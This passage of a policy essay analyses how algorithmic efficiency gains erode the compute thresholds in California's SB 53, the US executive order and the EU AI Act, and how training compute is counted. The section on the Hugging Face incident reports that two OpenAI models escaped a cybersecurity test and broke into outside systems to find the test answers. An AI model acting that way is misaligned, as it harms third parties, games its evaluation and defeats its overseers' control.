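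The narrow interval in this experiment therefore shows how repeatable the result is under those choices. It doesn't account for the difference between a run of 10^19 FLOP and one at the European threshold, which is a million times larger.

### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues think that scale explains most of the gap between their small experiments and the 2024 estimate. They trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each, where C is training compute:

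LSTM: error = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

transformer: error = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The transformer's error falls faster as compute grows, so its compute advantage increases with scale. The advantage grows in proportion to C^0.39, where C is the transformer's compute, or about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in C. If the two curves had the same exponent, the transformer would save the same proportion of compute at every scale. The team observed a 7.9-fold advantage at one level of error and a 29-fold advantage at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach.

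They found a second gain of this kind in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase in compute into parameters, so a run with ten times the compute would have about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much data. The 2022 work behind the scaling law above, known as Chinchilla after its model, showed that parameters and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

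Gundlach's team then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the move from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7-fold to the rebalancing, and 2.6-fold to everything else they included. Together these multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the first two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The other innovations appear to give modest gains at any scale.

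This extrapolation is long, so small errors in the exponents can change the total a lot. When the team varied the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, holding the result measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485- to 35,860-fold, or about 1.8- to 2.6-fold a year. A different way of varying it gave a range of 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap, since researchers have spent much less effort on training them at scale.

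### What this implies at 10^25 and 10^26

Nobody has run an experiment of this kind near the legal thresholds. The largest transformer in Gundlach's scaling experiment used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, which is fifty million times less than the European threshold and five hundred million times less than the American one. Any rate at those levels must therefore be extrapolated from smaller experiments or inferred from commercial models, whose compute is often an estimate.

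If the curves did continue that far, the past gains would look much larger. Gundlach and colleagues' formula for the rebalancing gives a saving of 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but about 46-fold at 10^25 and 130-fold at 10^26. But a legislature shouldn't add those savings to its forecast, because developers have already made them. Transformers date from 2017 and the rebalancing from 2022, before the first threshold was set in October 2023. The models that lawmakers had in mind already used both, so neither can reduce the compute needed to match those models.

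Gundlach's team uses a series of increasingly large modern mixture-of-experts transformers to show that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. The models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary modern transformers stays at twofold. For a threshold, the relevant baseline is the methods in use when the legislature set it, and a rate measured from 2012 can greatly overstate the gains made since the threshold was set.

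The compute needed may still be falling. Gundlach's study covers innovations only up to 2023, and developers have since put far more effort into reinforcement learning. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which he thinks is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Patel and Han also found that data contributed more than model design, but they suspect that better data may matter less for big models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good. If so, data would contribute less and model design more as training compute rises from 10^19 to 10^25 FLOP.

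Scale dependence also suggests that the compute needed for any one capability may fall more slowly as it gets smaller. An innovation that mainly helps large training runs saves a lot of compute when a capability needs 10^26 FLOP, but less once that capability needs only 10^23. If so, a legislature that extrapolated a rate measured near the frontier across several factors of ten would set its threshold lower than necessary.

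But the pattern may partly reflect what developers wanted. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers found methods suited to large runs because their employers were building ever larger ones. If compute had been fixed, they might have found ways to make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. A strict threshold would give developers a reason to stay just below it, which could speed up the efficiency gains that undermine it.

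Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, treats scale dependence as only weak evidence that past rates predict future ones poorly. That seems about right for the overall rate, because little is known about methods since 2023. The evidence against using a single rate at every scale is stronger.

### Why the estimates differ

| Work | What it compares | Fall in compute per year | Range |
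|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Error of 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8–6.3; later 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Capability of frontier models on 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 1–50 |
| Scher | Cheapest models to reach each score, 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median) or 57-fold (weighted) | 2–200, around his own estimate of 20 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Error in small runs, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1-fold | 1.8–2.6 |
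| Patel and Han | Benchmark scores in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57-fold | 1.49–1.65 |

Part of the spread in estimates comes from the difference between matching existing capabilities and advancing the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) measures both on the same data. Methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold over the period studied, while compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold, so compute accounts for most of the advance in the best models. The compute needed to reach modest capabilities below the frontier fell by a factor of up to 8,000. That figure also includes improvements specific to one developer or model, and developers differed by as much as 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same capability.

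Because of those differences between developers, catch-up can be faster than the improvement in methods. If an inefficient company is the first to reach a capability, an efficient rival can match it with much less compute using methods it already had. This fall in compute still matters to a regulator, because the rival's model may be below the threshold. But it happens only once, so the regulator shouldn't expect the same fall every year.

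Distillation widens the spread of estimates further. Ho and his co-authors left distilled models out of their main 2025 estimate because the compute of the final training run doesn't include the larger model that produced the training material. Scher kept them in, arguing that developers will naturally use existing models to train new ones. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho describes, kept 97% of the original model's ability with about 3% of its training compute. The right choice for a threshold depends on whether the law counts the larger model's compute.

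The measured rate also depends on the benchmark. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the best scores that developers could achieve with a given amount of pre-training compute. They used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and checked whether limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones. The limits held on four of six tasks, with errors below 2%, but the limit for mathematics kept rising. This is some of the best evidence that the compute needed for a capability falls slowly, at least for abilities that depend less on step-by-step reasoning. A regulator worried about cyberattacks could reasonably expect faster progress than these four tasks suggest, because programs, like mathematical answers, are easy to check automatically during training.

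Even on one benchmark, the measured fall in compute depends on the target score a researcher picks. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* illustrates this with an earlier study of image recognition, which found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012. Older methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better methods seem to contribute little. But older methods might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard target, which makes nearly all the progress seem to come from better methods.

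None of the estimates fully captures post-training, the work developers do on a model after pre-training. Ho's review cites gains of 5- to 30-fold from individual techniques and about tenfold from early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. A developer gets each gain only once, when it adopts the technique, so these figures can't simply be multiplied by an annual rate. With reasoning models, part of the apparent saving in training compute is also a shift of compute to the stage when the model answers questions.

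Several estimates happen to agree on roughly threefold a year, but they measure different things, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than it seems. One of the estimates comes from the price of using models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that, for openly available models, the price of a given score on a graduate-level science test fell 3.22-fold a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75). A company can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train, so this figure can't confirm a rate for training compute.

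### A range for setting thresholds

A legislature that wants its compute threshold to track a fixed danger can justify lowering it by a factor of 3 to 20 each year. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability, counting all training including post-training, falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Tenfold is a reasonable central figure, although Ho describes the evidence as shoddy. The right rate within the range depends on the capability, who can copy it, and what the law counts toward the threshold.

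The low end, around threefold, fits a capability that others can't easily copy. If the developer keeps its model private or restricts competitors' access, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI employees' use of Claude, a rival would have to develop the capability largely on its own. Threefold is also more suitable if the law counts the compute of any larger model used for distillation, or if the capability depends mainly on broad knowledge acquired in pre-training.

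Rates below threefold, such as the 1.57- and 2.1-fold results, describe pre-training from scratch with published methods. They would suit a rule that covers only that kind of training. Basing a general threshold on them is risky, because a developer trying to catch up can use every shortcut that the experiments left out.

The high end, around twentyfold, applies once somebody has released a model with the dangerous capability or sells access to one with few restrictions, because other developers can then train on its outputs. The high end is also the better assumption for mathematics and programming, and for a law that counts only the compute used in a model's own final training run.

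The sixtyfold figure is useful for testing whether a threshold would still work after a year of extremely fast efficiency gains. It is a poor basis for longer forecasts because Scher's data span less than three years and many of his steepest trend lines cover only a few months of 2025.

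## Working out how far a fixed threshold has drifted

Once a legislature has chosen a rate, it can calculate how far a fixed threshold has drifted. Suppose it sets the threshold at T FLOP because developers need that much compute for some dangerous capability, and better methods then cut the compute needed by a factor of g each year. After t years:

compute needed = T ÷ g^t

drift = T ÷ compute needed = g^t

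Drift is the ratio between the threshold as written and the compute that a developer now needs for the capability it originally marked. With a drift of 10, a developer could build the model that the legislature had in mind with a tenth of the compute stated in the law. Setting g^t equal to 10 and solving for t gives the time this takes:

years until tenfold drift = ln 10 ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Tenfold drift takes about 2.1 years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, 1.3 years at sixfold, and 0.6 years (about seven months) at sixtyfold. T doesn't appear in the result, so thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP set on the same day drift by the same factor, as long as methods improve equally at both scales.

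### From October 2023 to December 2026

President Biden's executive order set the threshold of 10^26 FLOP on 30 October 2023, about 3.1 years before the start of December 2026. Estimates of how far the threshold has drifted over that period differ widely depending on which published rate of algorithmic efficiency improvement is used.

| Fall in compute needed per year | Years until tenfold drift | Drift since October 2023 | Compute now equivalent to 10^26 (FLOP) |
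|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 3.1 | 10 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 30 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 260 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 1,300 | 7.9 × 10^22 |
| 20-fold | 0.8 | 11,000 | 9.3 × 10^21 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 325,000 | 3.1 × 10^20 |

If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a model trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would now match one trained with 10^26 FLOP using the methods of October 2023. Even at the slower rate of 2.1-fold a year, which Gundlach and colleagues derived from pre-training alone, the threshold would have drifted tenfold, as much as the gap between the American and European thresholds.

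Errors in the rate compound too. Ho's 80% interval for the yearly fall runs from 2- to 50-fold, so after one year the two ends differ by a factor of 25. After 3.1 years, the low end gives a drift of about 9-fold and the high end about 185,000-fold. The true range is probably narrower, because fast and slow years would partly cancel out, but a legislature can't use the formula alone to estimate the drift to within a factor of ten.

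The result also depends on the starting date. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but October 2023 seems the better starting point because the law's 10^26 FLOP threshold came from that month's executive order by way of an earlier bill. If legislators instead meant the threshold to mark what a developer could build with the methods of January 2026, it had drifted by a factor of only about 2.8 by December 2026 with efficiency growing threefold a year, or 5.3 with sixfold growth.

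No released model had used 10^26 FLOP in 2023, so the formula tracks the compute needed to match what a hypothetical model of that size could have done. It can't show that such a model would have been dangerous.

### Why the sixtyfold result isn't credible

If algorithmic efficiency improves sixtyfold a year, the equivalent of 10^26 FLOP falls to 3.1 × 10^20. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, and the ratio usually drawn from the Chinchilla work is about 20 training tokens per parameter. On these assumptions, 10^26 FLOP would train a model with about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, while 3.1 × 10^20 FLOP would train one with 1.6 billion parameters on 32 billion tokens. The smaller model would have to match the larger one with less than a five-hundredth of both the parameters and the training text.

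Better data and distillation can make a small model much stronger, but there must be some limit to what 1.6 billion parameters can hold, and the formula doesn't include one. It implies that if the sixtyfold rate continued, in under fifteen years a developer could match the original model with a single arithmetic operation.

Scher's rate might describe a single year but not many years in a row, because one-off catch-up by efficient companies contributed to it. If the compute needed fell sixtyfold in one year and threefold in each of the next two, the threshold would have drifted by a factor of 60 × 3 × 3 = 540, compared with 216,000 after three sixtyfold years.

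### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, Anthropic released information that lets outsiders partly check this arithmetic. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for safety as the company scales up its models, said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, these included models that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute, and that much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms.

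Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the post *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) the same day. It considers whether developers should agree on limits based on pre-training loss, a model's error in predicting text, measured before any later training. A second Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, notes that Kaplan's post contains the same claim about compute.

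If the claim is true, some of the most capable models already fall below the American threshold. SB 53, for example, wouldn't require a transparency report for most of the Claude models released in 2026.

The disclosure doesn't include a rate, but Ho and colleagues' capability scale allows a rough check. GPT-4 scored 1.60 on that scale and GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 2.65. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute adds about 0.168 to the score. To reach GPT-5's score with GPT-4's methods, a developer would therefore need:

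2 × 10^25 × e^((2.65 − 1.60) ÷ 0.168) ≈ 10^28 FLOP

A Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 was presumably at least as capable as GPT-5. If it used less than 10^26 FLOP, methods had become at least a hundred times more efficient since GPT-4's release in March 2023, a gain of roughly fourfold a year. Because some models used much less than 10^26 FLOP, the rate could be higher.

This check depends heavily on the figure of 0.168, which is uncertain. If the true figure were twice as large, the total gain would be about 4.5-fold, or 1.6-fold a year. The disclosure is therefore good evidence that capable models can fall below the threshold, but weak evidence for any particular rate of gain.

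Some of the improvement came after pre-training. According to IT之家's account of Kaplan's figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, but their scores on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Kaplan's explanation is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers or actions, can raise ability without changing pre-training loss.

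### How far to trust the claim

Anthropic's claim is self-reported, and the accounts of it don't include a total for any model, a list of the models below the threshold, or a full counting method. A model described as below 10^26 FLOP could have used 10% of that amount or 90%. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov points out that the type of operation is still unclear. This matters because chips perform operations on 8-bit numbers at least twice as fast as on 16-bit ones, so a developer can fit more of them into the same training run.

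Anthropic has an incentive to make this claim because it makes the company look more efficient than its competitors. But the claim also reveals that much of the company's work falls outside a law it supported, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information put the company at a competitive disadvantage. The general claim is plausible, but outsiders can't verify it without the totals.

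The word "most" also allows for exceptions. Nesov thinks Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26 FLOP and that several versions of Opus, the tier below them, used less. If he is right, the threshold still covers the strongest models but misses others that are far more capable than anything available in 2023.

Nesov had guessed that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but after the disclosure he considered a figure about four times lower. A regulator that relied on estimates like his could easily have misjudged whether these models crossed the threshold.

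### The Hugging Face incident and California's report

According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that relying on 10^26 FLOP alone had left an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, outside regulation. A California State Assembly committee paper says that in July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, where they had inferred that the test's answers might be.

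That explanation is hard to confirm because McCandlish also said that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training figures. The law's definition of an incident could have had the same effect. According to the National Law Review's summary, SB 53 requires reports of harm from a catastrophic risk, stolen model parameters or loss of control that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. A break-in at another company that injured nobody might not have to be reported, however much compute was used to train the model.

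In November 2026, California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report on how to strengthen its AI laws. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms, a description that fits the Hugging Face attack.

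The announcement mainly recommends oversight and emergency powers, not a new compute threshold. The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI systems to design their own successors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, instead of 15 days. The legislature would have to pass these measures before they could take effect.

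The compute threshold could still decide who has to comply. The announcement promises standards for "all AI developers", but UA.News describes them as applying to major developers of advanced models. If a new bill reused SB 53's definition of a frontier developer, a company that kept every model below 10^26 FLOP would avoid both the new duties and SB 53's existing ones.

CalMatters reports that one recommendation would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, which could help regulators anticipate drift. McCandlish expects AI systems to take over more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up algorithmic progress even if training runs hardly grow. That would raise g in the drift formula, and a threshold based on past rates would become outdated sooner than planned.

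### What a threshold of 10^25 would achieve

Anthropic treated 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it supported SB 53, but in June 2026 it recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require those developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency with the power to act on them. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the rules would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The Indian Express, in *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*, expects the rules to cover Anthropic and a handful of other companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta.

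McCandlish argues that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. If so, more of its models would fall between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. This is a reason to take the proposal seriously, although Anthropic is comparing itself with companies whose compute totals it doesn't know.

If 10^26 FLOP was the right threshold in October 2023, then a threshold ten times lower, 10^25, was right in about December 2025 if the drift is threefold a year, or February 2025 if it is sixfold. By December 2026, 10^25 was too high by a factor of about 3 at the slower rate and 26 at the faster one. To keep covering the danger the executive order was aimed at, a legislature would have to lower the threshold further than Anthropic proposes.

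But a legislature might care more about a capability that first appeared in 2026. If a model with that capability took F FLOP to train, the time until other developers can match it with less compute than the threshold T is:

years = ln(F ÷ T) ÷ ln g

Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, other developers could match it without crossing a 10^26 threshold after one year. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, they could do so after about seven months. With a threshold of 10^25, these periods would be 3.1 and 1.9 years. Developers may already be able to match the model with about 10^26 FLOP, because Nesov also thinks that methods introduced in 2026 cut the compute needed by about a factor of three.

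The revenue and spending conditions would keep small companies outside the rules, which limits the burden of lowering the threshold. But they also weaken the protection, because smaller companies can afford to reproduce a dangerous capability as methods improve. Under this proposal, a company with $100 million in revenue could do so without having to test for that capability, unless its research spending brought it within the rules.

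### Forecasts of too many models

Most warnings about fixed thresholds have concerned the opposite problem, a growing number of models above them. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast this growth by estimating the total compute available for AI and dividing it among models of different sizes. They assumed the total would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a 3.4-fold forecast based on chip supply and the 6.3-fold annual growth in total training compute from 2017 to 2023. For 2025 and 2026, they assigned 40% of the compute to training released models, and for the following two years, 30%.

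They divided that share among models using the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when the largest models took most of the compute. The largest model in 2023, for example, was Google's Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and models within a factor of ten of it accounted for about 90% of that year's training compute in their data. Their median estimates for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 FLOP (45 to 148). Epoch AI's projection of more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 is broadly consistent with these estimates.

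In April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and 2 above 10^26. To reach the medians, the first count would have to grow about 1.6-fold a year and the second about 2.7-fold. At those rates, the counts would be about 65 and 11 by the end of 2026.

Anthropic's disclosure is a reason to expect fewer models above 10^26 FLOP than the forecast implies. If a leading company can advance the frontier with less compute than that, the number of models above the threshold may grow more slowly than the industry's total compute. Kumar and Manning fitted their pattern to data ending in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of improvement. Still, one company's models are a small sample, and Anthropic says it is unusually efficient.

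The largest training runs may also be growing more slowly. At the historical rate of four- to fivefold a year from Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use about 3 to 6 × 10^27 FLOP. Nesov says Anthropic has postponed its next large pre-training run to January 2027, and he expects it to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would mean growth of about threefold a year since Gemini Ultra. He had previously expected 6 × 10^27, but some of the difference is because he was then counting 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones. This is one outsider's guess about one company, but it agrees with McCandlish's remark that people had overestimated Anthropic's compute.

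However, Kumar and Manning's medians are probably too low, especially for models well below the frontier, because the Epoch AI database they used includes only notable models, such as those with many citations or users. The forecast also differs from the number of models that a law would cover. Europe and the United States wouldn't regulate a model available only in China, for example, but they might regulate companies that modify someone else's model.

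### Too many models and too few

The Center for Data Innovation describes over-inclusion as a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk, but the number of models above the threshold doesn't show that they are harmless. A model trained competently with 10^26 FLOP will probably be at least as capable in 2028 as in 2023. If such a model would have been dangerous in 2023, all 81 models in the forecast could be dangerous too, unless society has become better at coping with them. The forecasts are stronger evidence of a growing workload for regulators than of a law that covers the wrong models.

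They do suggest that the threshold covers too many models if the law is meant to cover only frontier models, or if 10^26 FLOP was below the dangerous level to begin with, which is quite possible.

A single compute threshold can cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one, because ability depends on both compute and methods. Suppose one company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP using methods that are two years out of date, and another trains one with 8 × 10^25 FLOP using the latest methods. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer with the latest methods could match the first model with 1.2 × 10^26 ÷ 3^2, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The second model therefore has six times the effective compute of the first, but only the first is above the American threshold.

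Kaplan found a similar mismatch between two real OpenAI models, according to IT之家. GPT-4.5 had a lower pre-training loss than o3, at 0.876 compared with 0.902, but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have restricted GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A threshold that counted only pre-training compute could have the same flaw, because developers usually lower pre-training loss by using more compute.

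In the example of the two companies, lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would cover the stronger model. But by Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, it would also roughly double the number of models above the threshold by the end of 2028. Raising it to 10^27 would reduce that number, but then the law would cover neither company's model.

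## Deciding which computation counts

The drift calculations treat a model's training compute as known, but it depends on which operations the law counts. Some of the work that makes a model capable falls outside the legal definition, so a developer can do as much computation as before and report less of it. A threshold can therefore weaken even if methods stop improving.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If training methods become three times as efficient, a developer needs only 4 × 10^25 FLOP and falls below the American threshold. The developer's count is also 4 × 10^25 FLOP if methods stay the same but two-thirds of the computation goes into generating training data, which the law doesn't count. The legislature has to lower the threshold to make up for the efficiency gain. If the problem is uncounted computation, it can widen the definition of what counts instead.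 That is the better remedy because a lower threshold would also cover weaker models whose computation was already fully counted.

California's SB 53 covers the counting of computation in one sentence (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) have an annex on it. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

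| Computation | California SB 53 | Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | No mention | Counted, including discarded samples |
| Generating public synthetic data | No mention | Left out |
| Training the larger model behind a distilled one | No mention | Left out |
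| Answering users after release | No mention | Left out |

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Pre-training gives a model its general abilities and is the easiest part to measure. The European Commission lets providers calculate training compute from chip-hours or from parameters and tokens, and accepts an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, an error of that size equals about three months of that decline, so it matters only for models close to the threshold. The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so in Europe an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. Outsiders find pre-training compute harder to estimate. FIZ Karlsruhe's *GPAI Consultation*, a German research institute's response to the draft guidelines, points out that developers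 usually publish a model's parameter count but less often the number of training tokens.

Fine-tuning can teach a model a specialised skill or remove its safeguards, typically for less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. Leaving fine-tuning out of the count would rarely change which side of the threshold a model falls on. Reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and a program or another model scores them, can use much more compute. It can raise ability with almost no change in pre-training loss, as it did from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, so a law that counted only pre-training would not count the compute behind such a gain.

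The usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens underestimates the compute used in reinforcement learning, because the model must also generate the attempts it learns from, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters that generates 20 trillion tokens of attempts uses 2 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP before training on them. The developer can still measure this compute from chip-hours. SB 53 names reinforcement learning, and its wording seems broad enough to include generating the attempts. The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it exempts the training of separate reward models, which score the attempts. A developer could therefore put more compute into training a better reward model without raising its count.

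### When another company modifies the model

SB 53 counts the original training run together with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. For example, 7 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning add up to 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the 10^26 threshold.

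The text is less clear about a company that modifies somebody else's model. The model's compute count appears to include the original training run, even if another company carried it out. But the definition of a frontier developer, in AGORA's copy, depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". A start-up that uses 10^24 FLOP to modify an open model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP might have a frontier model without being a frontier developer. On that reading, nobody would have to provide a transparency report for the modified version.

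The European Commission treats any further work by the original provider, before or after release, as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final version applies this test only to such downstream companies. The Commission expects the test to affect them only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*.

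The European Commission justifies its relative test by pointing out that a larger model takes more compute to train on the same amount of new data. But the test sets a very high limit for the largest models. A company could add 9 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the European threshold, to a model trained with 3 × 10^26 and remain below a third. If the company didn't know the original figure and couldn't estimate it, the guidelines would set the limit at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is a thirtieth of the limit based on the real figure. The Commission has some room to correct such results, because the one-third test is only an indication of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

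There is also a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total, 1.05 × 10^25, is above the threshold, but the first company's own model is below it. The second company isn't a provider by the one-third test, because it added only 31% of the original compute. The draft in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) would have covered this case by adding the two amounts together if the second company knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to know it. The section on modified models in the final guidelines has no such provision.

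According to the California State Assembly's analysis of a version of SB 1047, a new state body would have set a separate compute threshold for the fine-tuning of models that the bill already covered. The body could have set that threshold low enough to include a small modification of a very capable model.

### Data written by other models

Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, meaning text that a model has written, because they can choose its subject and filter it for quality. Generating this text uses computation outside the training run. If the law doesn't count that computation, a developer can generate a great deal of text, keep only the best, and train on a smaller but better dataset, which lowers the total counted toward the threshold.

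The European Commission closes most of this gap. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100. A developer can log this computation when it runs the model itself, but when it buys the data from another company, it may not know how many samples the seller threw away. The AI Office's draft therefore allowed reasonable estimates.

The computation used to generate public synthetic data doesn't count, because a developer may be unable to tell that data apart from other text on the internet. However, a developer could use this exemption to remove computation from its own total by publishing the data first. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would also exempt free, openly available resources, but suggests that regulators could still count anything the developer itself had released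 shortly before using it, for example within six months.

Under a broad rule, a regulator might count the same computation more than once. If a company uses one private dataset to train five models, the computation used to generate it should count toward each model's total, since each benefits. But adding up the five totals would overstate how much computation the company had done.

Compute is harder to count for merged models. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, trains two copies further in different ways, using 10^24 FLOP on each, and then averages their parameters. Adding the totals for the two copies gives 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, while counting the shared pre-training once gives 9 × 10^24. The Commission requires providers to include the compute used to produce merged parameters, but it has no explicit rule for pre-training that the merged models share. Counting it once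 seems right, because the developer ran it only once.

### The larger model behind a distilled one

A distilled model, or "student", gets much of its ability from the computation used to train a larger "teacher" model. Casper and colleagues consider leaving out that computation the most important loophole in narrow counting rules. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted training budget of $6 million. That budget excludes the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which V3 partly learned.

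Casper and his co-authors thought that the European Commission's 2025 draft agreed with them about counting teacher models, but FIZ Karlsruhe found the draft's position unclear. The Commission's final guidelines expressly exclude the compute used to train the teacher models in distillation. The compute a teacher uses to generate private training data still counts. This distinction is easy to miss. A 2025 post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, states that a distilled model's count includes the original model's compute.

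When a provider distils its own model, it may be unclear whether the student is a separate model. The guidelines treat later development of a model as part of the same model, and mention distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary. A student trained from scratch has its own pre-training run, which suggests that it is a separate model. If the Commission treated it as a version of the teacher, the provider's duties for the teacher would also apply to the student, regardless of the student's own compute count.

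New York's RAISE Act itself covered distilled models until amendments in March 2026 replaced that coverage with California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation. California's wording refers to modifications of a "preceding foundation model". Distillation normally trains a second model and leaves the first, the teacher, unchanged, so the teacher's compute is hard to fit into that wording. The Illinois definition has the same weakness.

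There are two reasonable objections to adding the teacher's compute to the student's. A company that pays for access to a teacher may not know how much compute the teacher's developer used. Even if it did, the sum would be a poor guide to ability, since a tiny student of a 10^26 FLOP teacher would have a higher count than the teacher. But leaving the teacher's compute out makes a strong student look weak. A separate clause for distilled models, with its own minimum size or a capability test, could avoid both errors. New York gave up that option when it adopted California's definition.

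### One model under different rules

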